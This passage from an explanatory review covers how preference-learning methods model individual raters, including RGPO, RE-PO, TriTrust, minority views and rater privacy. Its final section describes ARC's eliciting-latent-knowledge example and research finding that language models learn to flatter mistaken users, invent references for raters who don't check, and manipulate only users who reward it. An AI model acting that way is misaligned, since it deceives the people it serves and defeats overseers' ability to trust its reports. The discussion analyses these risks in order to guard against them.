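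Modeling the rater made more difference on a smaller dataset, in which 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly, BoRaEM 69.6% and Crowd-BT 70.0%. Crowd-BT's lead over BoRaEM may mean that these workers made some errors even on pairs with a large difference in difficulty, but 0.4 percentage points on 472 passages is weak evidence.

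Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the face data, until they made up 44% of all workers. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Plain Bradley-Terry and BARP became much less accurate. BARP has a parameter for favouritism but none for carelessness. BoRaEM and two models from 2020 that also use a multiplier were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. The robustness therefore comes from the multiplier, not the new fitting procedure, whose clearest advantage is speed. BoRaEM took 6.6 seconds on the face data, while the 2020 model with the same formula took 83.

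Modelling the rater can also reduce accuracy. In simulations with no reversed raters and only a few comparisons per rater, plain Bradley-Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT because there was too little data to estimate their extra parameters. A developer who has already screened the raters and has only a few judgements from each has little reason to use either method.

### Cleaning the labels before training a language model

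BoRaEM gives each item its own score, so it cannot score an answer that nobody has compared. A reward model can, because it computes the score from the text. Developers can account for raters either by cleaning the preference labels before training or by estimating the raters' reliability while the language model trains.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, clean the labels first. Their method, RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization), treats each comparison as an item with three possible latent labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It fits a confusion matrix for each rater with the Dawid-Skene EM procedure, takes the most probable label for each pair, and discards the ties. A rater's reliability score is the average of their matrix's diagonal.

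RGPO then gives each remaining pair a weight in the training loss. It adds up the reliability scores behind each answer, ignoring votes for a tie, and converts them into shares $P_A$ and $P_B$. The weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right), \qquad s = 1 + P_A \log_2 P_A + P_B \log_2 P_B,$$

where $s$ is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. With four equally reliable raters, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. Huang and colleagues describe the weight on contentious pairs as minimal, but by this formula a split pair keeps 57% of the weight of a unanimous one, and no choice of $\lambda$ can bring it below half. One of their own examples is a question about keeping food warm, on which four raters split two against two. RGPO declared a winner and kept the pair.

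The researchers used two datasets of human preferences. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each judged by four of 227 raters, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs, each with up to six judgements. They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. A judge model then compared the trained models' answers with answers from older versions of GPT-4. The table shows how often it preferred the trained models' answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

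| Data | Training method | Llama, majority label | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, majority label | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

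RGPO raised the score in 32 of the 36 comparisons across all benchmarks and measures, 15 times by a statistically significant margin, and lowered it slightly in the other four. The largest gains for Llama came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made the model much worse. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, ordinary training cut the model's win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than before training.

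When Huang and colleagues switched off parts of the method for Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the inferred labels mattered much more than the weights. The length-adjusted win rate was 35.6% for plain DPO, 35.8% with only the weights, 37.5% with only the inferred labels, and 38.3% with both. Using $s$ directly as the weight, which suppresses split pairs far more strongly, gave 35.5%. Changing $\lambda$ moved the result between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear pattern, a range as wide as the gain from the whole method.

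The inferred labels differ from the majority labels mainly in the number of ties, which rose from 12% to 29% of pairs on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. RGPO therefore trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs, which accounts for the 19% cut in training time. Much of the benefit may come simply from dropping doubtful pairs. The researchers tested a simpler filter that removed judgements whose raters had said they weren't confident. It did worse than RGPO (36.1%), but it removed only 4% of judgements. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the closest votes, without estimating anything about the raters.

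Huang and colleagues' model has no difficulty term, although they say that its reliability scores account for difficulty and so don't unfairly penalise raters who judged many ambiguous pairs. Like Dawid-Skene, the model therefore overrates people who judged easy items. If Ana judges only pairs with a reward gap of 0.5 and Dan, who is equally discerning, judges only pairs with a gap of 3, their matrices will show accuracies of 62% and 95%. If the two then disagreed about a new pair, the model would give odds of 12 to 1 that Dan was right, when the odds should be even.

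The tie label partly solves the problem, since the model can label very close pairs as ties. But a rater who picks a side on those pairs is then penalized with a low value in the tie row. A rater who is right 95% of the time when one answer is better but never declares a tie has a reliability score of (0.95 + 0.95 + 0)/3 = 0.63. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65, so a score near that average doesn't necessarily mean the rater was careless.

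HelpSteer2 doesn't say who gave which judgement, so RGPO used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in, treating all the first judgements as coming from "rater 0", all the second ones from "rater 1", and so on. These six raters had reliability scores ranging from 0.48 to 0.70, and they used the scale differently. If the order were random, each would be a blend of everyone and all six would look alike, so position does carry some information, but it isn't clear what. One of the paper's two HelpSteer2 examples has six judgements and the other has five, so the last position is filled only for some pairs, and it may look different because those pairs are different. The gains on HelpSteer2 are evidence for relabelling and dropping pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether modelling individual people helps.

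### Estimating reliability during training

*RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one judgement per pair. It puts the flip probability from Crowd-BT inside the training loss. In DPO, an answer's reward is implied by how much more probable training has made it, so the language model provides an estimate of which answer is better throughout training. RE-PO compares each vote with the current estimate.

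Let $p$ be the model's probability that the recorded winner really is better, and $q_j$ the rater's current reliability. The probability that the vote is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,q_j}{p\,q_j + (1-p)(1-q_j)}.$$

The language model then trains on a soft label, $w$ for the recorded winner and $1-w$ for the other answer. After each batch, the rater's reliability moves a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of their votes in that batch. If a rater has a reliability of 0.9 and votes for an answer that the model gave a 20% chance of being better, the vote has a 69% probability of being correct. That probability falls to 32% if the model gave the answer a 5% chance.

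Cao and colleagues write that a low $w$ reverses the direction of training, towards the true preference. By their formula, that happens only for raters with a reliability below one half. The push towards the recorded winner is $w - p$, which is 0.49 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, compared with 0.80 and 0.95 under ordinary DPO. For raters who are right more often than wrong, RE-PO therefore weakens the push from suspicious votes without reversing it, much as forward correction does for a classifier.

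The largest reported gain for DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B, came from data with no rater identities. Cao and colleagues treated all the votes as coming from a single virtual rater, so this gain shows the value of allowing for wrong labels, not of telling raters apart. The gain was smaller with other starting reliabilities or update speeds, which gave results between 30.1% and 33.4%.

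The test with real raters used MultiPref and estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 people. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most raters had a final reliability near 1, but a tail of much lower values appeared regardless of the starting value. The experiment didn't include a version with one shared reliability, so it can't show how much of the gain came from individual estimates.

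RE-PO estimates raters' reliability from their agreement with the model being trained, whereas RGPO uses their agreement with one another. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In a test with a small language model, the estimates also closely followed the amount of noise they had added to each simulated rater's labels. They acknowledge, however, that if the model starts with the wrong preferences, RE-PO will underestimate the reliability of the raters who could have corrected it.

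### Raters who are reliably wrong

A rater who misreads the form and always marks the worse answer is very informative if the model can detect the reversal. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, first released January 2026) applies this idea to simulated robots, where experts compare two clips of behaviour and a neural network learns the reward. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each expert a multiplier between −1 and 1. During training, the multiplier rises when the expert prefers the clip to which the network currently assigns the higher reward, and falls when they prefer the other one. An expert's preferences can therefore end up trusted, ignored or inverted.

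Reversing the sign of every multiplier and of the whole reward leaves all predictions unchanged, the same ambiguity as the flipped labels in the Dawid-Skene model. If training settles on the wrong sign, the robot learns to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in all the experts. The first training step is then roughly a plain vote, so the majority sets the sign before any expert gains or loses influence.

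They tested the starting point in 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, who chose the worse clip more often than not. Training that started at zero found the correct direction every time. Training that started from a large random reward found it in only 36% of runs, because whichever experts happened to agree with that reward gained trust. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, the method that starts at zero failed every time, because it follows the majority and the comparisons contain no evidence that the majority is wrong.

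In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, with one of the four experts reversed, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. The next best method, which filters out suspicious comparisons without tracking who made them, succeeded about half as often. In another task, a reversed expert was more useful than a random one. With two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. When a third random expert replaced the reversed one, it scored 263. Those figures average only five runs each, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four such pairs of settings.

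Hosseini and colleagues also compared the multiplier with a flip probability on the same reward network. The multiplier version reached a score of about 950 and stayed there, while the flip version levelled off around 850 and later dropped to about 700. This doesn't show which formula describes people better, because the simulated experts had multipliers of exactly 1, 0 or −1, and flip probabilities of 0, one half and 1 describe them equally well. The difference must come from how smoothly training went. The test also contained no expert with an error floor.

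### Inferring a new rater's reward from examples

All of these methods assume one shared reward and treat departures from it as error. Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) instead give each type of person their own reward and try to infer it, without retraining, from a few past choices placed in the model's input. This resembles putting a rater's past labels in a prompt, but they analyse a single-layer transformer with linear attention, which is simple enough for exact mathematics.

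They prove that such a model can remain wrong about a new rater even with unlimited data from that rater, because it averages the rater's choices and multiplies the result by numbers fixed in training, although the relationship between choices and rewards is nonlinear. Suppose the answers in each pair differ only in whether they include an example. One rater values examples at 1 point and picks that answer 73% of the time. Another values them at 4 points and picks it 98% of the time. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means always, their averages are 0.46 and 0.96. A multiplier of 2.16 converts the first average into the correct reward of 1, but the second into 2.1 instead of 4. The model then predicts that the second rater will pick the answer with an example 89% of the time instead of 98%.

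Sun and colleagues prove a limit of a one-layer model, which doesn't support their broader conclusion that adaptation from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. In the example, a curved conversion recovers both rewards exactly. More generally, Liu and colleagues show that fitting a reward that is linear in known features amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences, which recovers the weights when the comparisons are numerous and varied enough.

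Sun and colleagues' remedy is still interesting when examples are few. They add the time the rater took to choose, reasoning that people decide faster when their preference is strong. Ten choices that all go the same way fit a reward of 3 about as well as a reward of 10, and response times could help separate the two. They report that adding response times improved predictions on simulated data and on records of human decisions. However, a very fast choice by a paid rater may also mean that the rater didn't read the answers.

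### When the rater changes

A multiplier, a flip probability and a confusion matrix all describe a rater with fixed habits. People do contradict themselves, but that alone doesn't refute the models. Suppose a rater pays attention on 70% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. The probability of choosing A is then

$$0.7\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.3 \times 0.5,$$

which is exactly the flip model with $q_j = 0.85$. Lapses that come at random are already part of Crowd-BT, and they're a good reason to prefer it to a multiplier.

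Steady change is more harmful. If a rater's reliability is 0.95 in the morning and 0.75 in the afternoon, a model with one parameter will settle near 0.85. It then gives every vote odds of about 6 to 1, when the correct odds are 19 to 1 in the morning and 3 to 1 in the afternoon. Separate parameters for each session would fix this, but each estimate would have half as much data.

Hosseini and colleagues provide some evidence that a fixed parameter loses information, though only from simulated experts. When one of the four experts reversed their judgements at random a quarter or half of the time, the method still learned the right reward in every run, but that expert's trust was near zero or slightly positive. If the reversals had come in blocks, a model that knew the blocks could have used all the expert's votes. The researchers leave trust that varies with the situation to future work, but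 they describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that lets a rater's multiplier depend on what is being judged. This would suit a programmer who judges code well but poetry poorly.

A change in what the rater wants is different from a change in attention. Sun and colleagues motivate their method partly by arguing that people's criteria shift as they gain experience, though they present this as a premise, not a finding. If so, a model that takes a person's latest choices as input could adapt to the change, while a stored parameter would average old and new preferences.

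Developers could measure such changes by repeating some comparisons within one session and others a few weeks later. If raters reverse 15% of their choices in both cases, a fixed error rate is a reasonable description. If they reverse 15% within a session and 30% weeks later, the raters have changed in some way. Developers couldn't tell from the repeats alone whether the raters' care or values had changed, but reversals on pairs with a clearly wrong answer would suggest it was their care.

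## Risks of putting rater identity into training targets

A model trained on labels that identify the rater can correct for each rater's habits. But it may also rely on those habits instead of the item, discount raters with unusual views, expose raters who expected to stay anonymous, or reproduce the mistakes a developer wanted to remove.

### Learning the rater instead of the task

The best-known evidence of shortcuts comes from datasets whose raters also wrote the items. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which online workers wrote questions or sentences to go with particular answers. If a worker tends to use certain phrases with certain answers, a model can learn those phrases and do well on that worker's examples without learning the task.

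Geva and colleagues trained BERT on each dataset with and without the writer's ID. They then tested it on groups of five writers whose work was not in the training data, and compared the results with those on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Largest average drop on five new writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23.3 points |
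| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 9.5 points |
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 4.6 points |

Including the writer's ID raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). Deleting the IDs wouldn't have removed the identity information, because BERT could often recognise prolific writers from the text alone. It identified the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA with an F1 score of 0.8, and the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, the largest dataset, the F1 scores were below 0.5.

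On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of new writers. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, it fell for about half of the groups. New writers might write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the main problem there was unfamiliar writing, not difficulty. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

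Raters who only label text don't leave their writing style in it, so a model has less to exploit. It can still learn how often each rater uses each label, and it can sometimes infer the rater from the topic if one person judged most of the comments on that topic. The damage also seems smaller than in the 2019 study. When Deng and colleagues, and later Orlikowski and colleagues, tested their models on new raters, the gain from rater identity usually disappeared, but performance fell little further.

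Adding a rater ID sometimes doesn't improve predictions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted how offensive individual raters would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 with the text alone and 0.92 with an ID added. It fell to 0.69 when the model instead received the rater's demographics and their answers to a survey about online content. The raters had labelled only about 20 comments each, and the researchers suspect that a language model makes poor use of an arbitrary ID.

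A model may also learn some raters better than others. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines how people label unstated links, such as cause or contrast, between two pieces of text, and warns that training can favour the raters who label the most items. Two raters often chose "no relation" when a link was hard to interpret, but the model predicted that label too rarely for them. Their habit depended on the item's difficulty, which makes it harder to learn than a general preference for one label.

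Geva and colleagues recommend that no rater appear in both the training and the test data. This is the right test for a system that will serve new people, but it is too strict for one that only has to predict known raters. A developer can test on both new and known raters and compare the results. If the model does much worse on new raters, moving a few of their labels into training shows whether the cause is unfamiliar raters or hard items.

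**Hiding IDs at random.** Another safeguard is to replace some of the IDs with a shared "unknown rater" during training, so the model also learns to predict from the text alone. This gives it a sensible fallback for new raters, but one weighted toward the raters who labelled most. Suppose one rater supplied 60% of the labels and calls 90% of one kind of comment toxic. Nine others supplied the rest, and each calls 20% of such comments toxic. The prediction for an unknown rater is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, even though nine of the ten raters would usually call the comment non-toxic. Giving each rater the same total weight in training lowers the prediction to 27%.

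### Minority views scored as errors

Suppose five people label 1,000 comments. On 800 ordinary comments, half of them toxic, each rater is right 95% of the time. The other 200 are jokes about a religion that only one of the raters, Eva, belongs to. She calls 95% of the jokes toxic, and each of the other four calls 95% of them harmless.

A Dawid-Skene model assumes one latent label per comment, so when four raters disagree with Eva about the jokes, it infers that the jokes are harmless and counts most of her labels on them as false alarms. She flagged about 20 ordinary comments and 190 jokes among the 600 comments the model classifies as harmless, a false-alarm rate of 35%. Her "toxic" label therefore multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by only 0.95/0.35 = 2.7, compared with 19 for each of the others. The model also gives her label this lower weight on ordinary comments, where she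 is as accurate as they are.

If Eva is the only one of five raters to flag a joke, the vote share still reflects her objection, but the model gives a probability of only about 1 in 72,000 that the joke is toxic. A developer who looked for contested comments among the model's uncertain predictions would miss it. A platform that removed raters who agree with the inferred labels less than 80% of the time would also remove Eva, who agrees 77% of the time.

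With fewer labels per comment, weighting can even overturn votes that the minority wins. If one rater in five in a large crowd shares Eva's view, and three raters are drawn at random for each joke, at least two of the three will find the joke toxic in 10.4% of cases, ignoring slips. A majority vote would label those jokes toxic. With the error rates above, the model gives only a 21% probability of "toxic" after a two-to-one vote for that label, so it keeps the minority's label only when all three raters share that view, which happens for 0.8% of the jokes.

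Real datasets contain many raters who often disagree with the majority. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When raters judged whether posts expressed disgust, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. When raters judged sentiment, about a third of 1,481 had very low agreement. White raters averaged 0.42 on this task and Black raters 0.37, a significant difference, but agreement varied far more within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

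However, some raters in a small minority are wrong. Eva might have misread the instructions and thought any joke about religion counted as toxic. Her labels would be the same, but discounting them would be correct. Asking her again wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because she could repeat a misreading as consistently as a sincere judgment. Prabhakaran and colleagues also accept that low agreement can come from careless labels or a misunderstood task. The developer needs other evidence, such as Eva's reasons, her answers to items with known labels, or the views of other people whom the jokes target.

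Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts which group a comment targets and how raters from that group would score it. They argue that members of the targeted group are most affected by the comment and usually have the most relevant experience. The system reduced the average error in predicting the target group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59. In a hand check of 100 comments, it identified the target groups exactly in 58% of cases and at least partly in 81%. It can flag comments on which the target group is likely to disagree with the majority, but members of a group also disagree with one another. Fleisig and colleagues therefore say that such predictions should support the recruitment of more diverse raters, not replace it.

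Predicting each rater's label avoids forcing one answer on jokes. In experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), giving the model rater IDs brought its predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, especially on texts that divided people. But such models are still least accurate for raters who often disagree with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. With ratings scaled to a range of 1, squared error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others. For yes-or-no predictions, that means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels.

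Part of this extra error is unavoidable because careless raters disagree with others more often and are harder to predict. The study doesn't separate them from consistent dissenters like Eva. The number of labels a rater had given made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to eliminate the extra error.

Partial pooling pulls raters with few labels towards the average, which helps Eva when the model estimates her accuracy but hurts her when it predicts her opinions. If she has labelled 20 comments and agreed with the consensus on 15, while the average rater agrees 91% of the time, a prior that counts as much as 20 labels raises her estimated accuracy from 75% to 83%. The model then discounts her labels less. But if she flagged 18 out of 20 jokes and the average rater flags 23%, the same prior gives an estimate of 57%, far below her actual rate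 of 90%. Pooling within groups avoids this if the developer knows which groups differ, as *NUTMEG* assumes.

### What labels reveal about raters

Labels on politics, religion or toxic language can reveal a rater's beliefs, and so can a vector learned from those labels. Deng and colleagues grouped the raters of a sentiment dataset into five clusters using their annotation embeddings and found that each cluster had different typical demographic features. They chose the number of clusters by eye and did not test whether an embedding could predict any one person's demographics. An annotation embedding records only how often a rater uses each label, so it can't reveal more than the label counts do. An annotator embedding may hold more, because it can also represent how a person reacts to particular topics.

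Nobody seems to have published a study that identified raters from their labels alone, but an attack on film ratings shows how it could work. Netflix had released the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) scored each record by how well it matched a few films a person was known to have rated, and the approximate ratings and dates. Two to eight ratings could be enough to identify a subscriber, even if some were wrong and the dates were off by two weeks. Using public reviews from the Internet Movie Database, they found the Netflix records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

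The attack works because each person rates only a few films, so almost nobody else has a similar record. Raters likewise label only a small share of the items in a dataset. If each comment has five raters, knowing that someone labelled a particular comment narrows the search to five people, however large the crowd is. If comments are assigned at random, knowing a second one usually identifies the person. But the attacker has to know which comments the person labelled, and raters have little reason to publish a list of their paid work, whereas film fans do publish their opinions. The risk is greater if a colleague saw the work, or if the same ID appears in several datasets.

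A rater's ID can also reveal who they are. *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (UT Austin News, 2013) reported that Amazon identified workers on its Mechanical Turk labour platform by the same 14-character code it used for their other activity on Amazon. Searching the web for the code often turned up product reviews, wish lists, and the worker's name and picture. A developer can prevent this by giving raters new random IDs for each dataset.

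Random IDs do little to hide raters' identities if the dataset also describes the raters in detail. In the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 91% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to only one rater. Anyone who knew a rater's answers could therefore usually find all of that person's labels. Asking fewer questions reduces the risk and may reduce accuracy only slightly. A model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an average error of 0.79, the same as a model given the full demographics.

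Written explanations probably reveal more than labels do. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents re-identified participants in interviews that Anthropic had released, with far less time and expertise than earlier attacks required. Interviews contain much more personal detail than yes-or-no labels, but raters who explain their labels also leave samples of their writing. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) trained a classifier to distinguish hundreds of authors using the vectors of their sentences. It needed only 10 to 50 sentences per author and did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. Training the vectors to resist such attacks cut the attacks' success by about 80% and made the vectors slightly less useful. These results are for text vectors and may not carry over to rater embeddings.

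Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, to include demographic information when they can do so responsibly, and to document how raters were recruited and assigned. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that the privacy risk is usually low in medicine, because the raters are consenting professionals and re-identifying them from random IDs would take a lot of prior knowledge and effort. This is reasonable for a large pool of raters, but if a panel has three radiologists whose names are known, colleagues might guess which labels belong to whom and see how often each one missed a disease.

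Withholding individual labels also has a drawback, because outsiders couldn't check whether aggregation had removed a minority's view. A sensible compromise is to publish the labels under random IDs, keep detailed profiles and written explanations under a data-use agreement, and delete the rater embeddings from any published model that doesn't need them.

### Rewarding a model for a rater's mistakes

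A model that predicts a particular rater's labels scores better if it reproduces that rater's consistent mistakes. Suppose a rater labels 100 comments, mislabels five at random, and always misses coded greetings, which appear in ten others. A model that gives the correct label every time matches 85 of the rater's labels, while one that has learned to let coded greetings pass matches 95. Neither model can match the five random mistakes, except by chance, because they are unpredictable.

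The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the general problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which asks how to get an AI system to report what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the screen still shows it in place. Developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the AI knows, using cases where people can judge the answer correctly. On those cases, a reporter that gives the AI's actual knowledge would do no better than one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. The two reporters differ only when people are fooled, and the people supplying the training answers would get those cases wrong.

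Training on "what this rater would say" teaches a model to report the rater's opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. This is harmless if the question is which joke a person finds funnier, because the person's opinion is the correct answer, but it is a problem if the question is whether a proof is valid or a medical claim is true.

Using such predictions as a reward also risks teaching a language model to mislead raters who don't check its answers. Suppose an invented reference raises an answer's reward by 1 point with raters who don't check references and lowers it by 3 points with raters who do. If one rater in three checks, an invented reference changes the average reward by (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33, so training on a shared reward discourages it. But if the language model can tell who is judging, it gains by inventing references for the two-thirds who don't check. It can do this without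 a rater ID if the conversation shows how careful the person is.

Research since ARC's report suggests this is a realistic concern. Language models trained on human feedback often shift their answers towards views the user has expressed, even when the user is mistaken. In experiments with simulated users, models have learned to manipulate only the users who reward manipulation, while behaving normally with everyone else. These findings concern adaptation to users in general, so they don't show that adding rater IDs to the training data makes the problem worse.

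With forward correction, a developer can discard the raters' confusion matrices after training and keep a classifier that predicts the latent label. If other raters recognise the coded greetings, one rater's failure to recognise them should mostly disappear from the classifier, provided training has assigned the mistakes to that rater's matrix. In reward learning, a developer can drop each rater's bias term and train the language model on the shared reward, which removes the direct incentive to tailor answers to the rater. Rater effects are harder to remove from a network with rater embeddings, because it has no setting for "no rater" unless the developer hid some rater IDs during training.

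Removing the rater-specific part of a prediction doesn't correct an error that almost all raters make, and only items with known answers can reveal such an error. If most raters are wrong about the same 2% of comments, a random test set of 500 contains about ten of those comments, too few to measure how often the model copies the raters' mistake. Experts can deliberately collect more of them, but only for kinds of mistakes that someone has already noticed.
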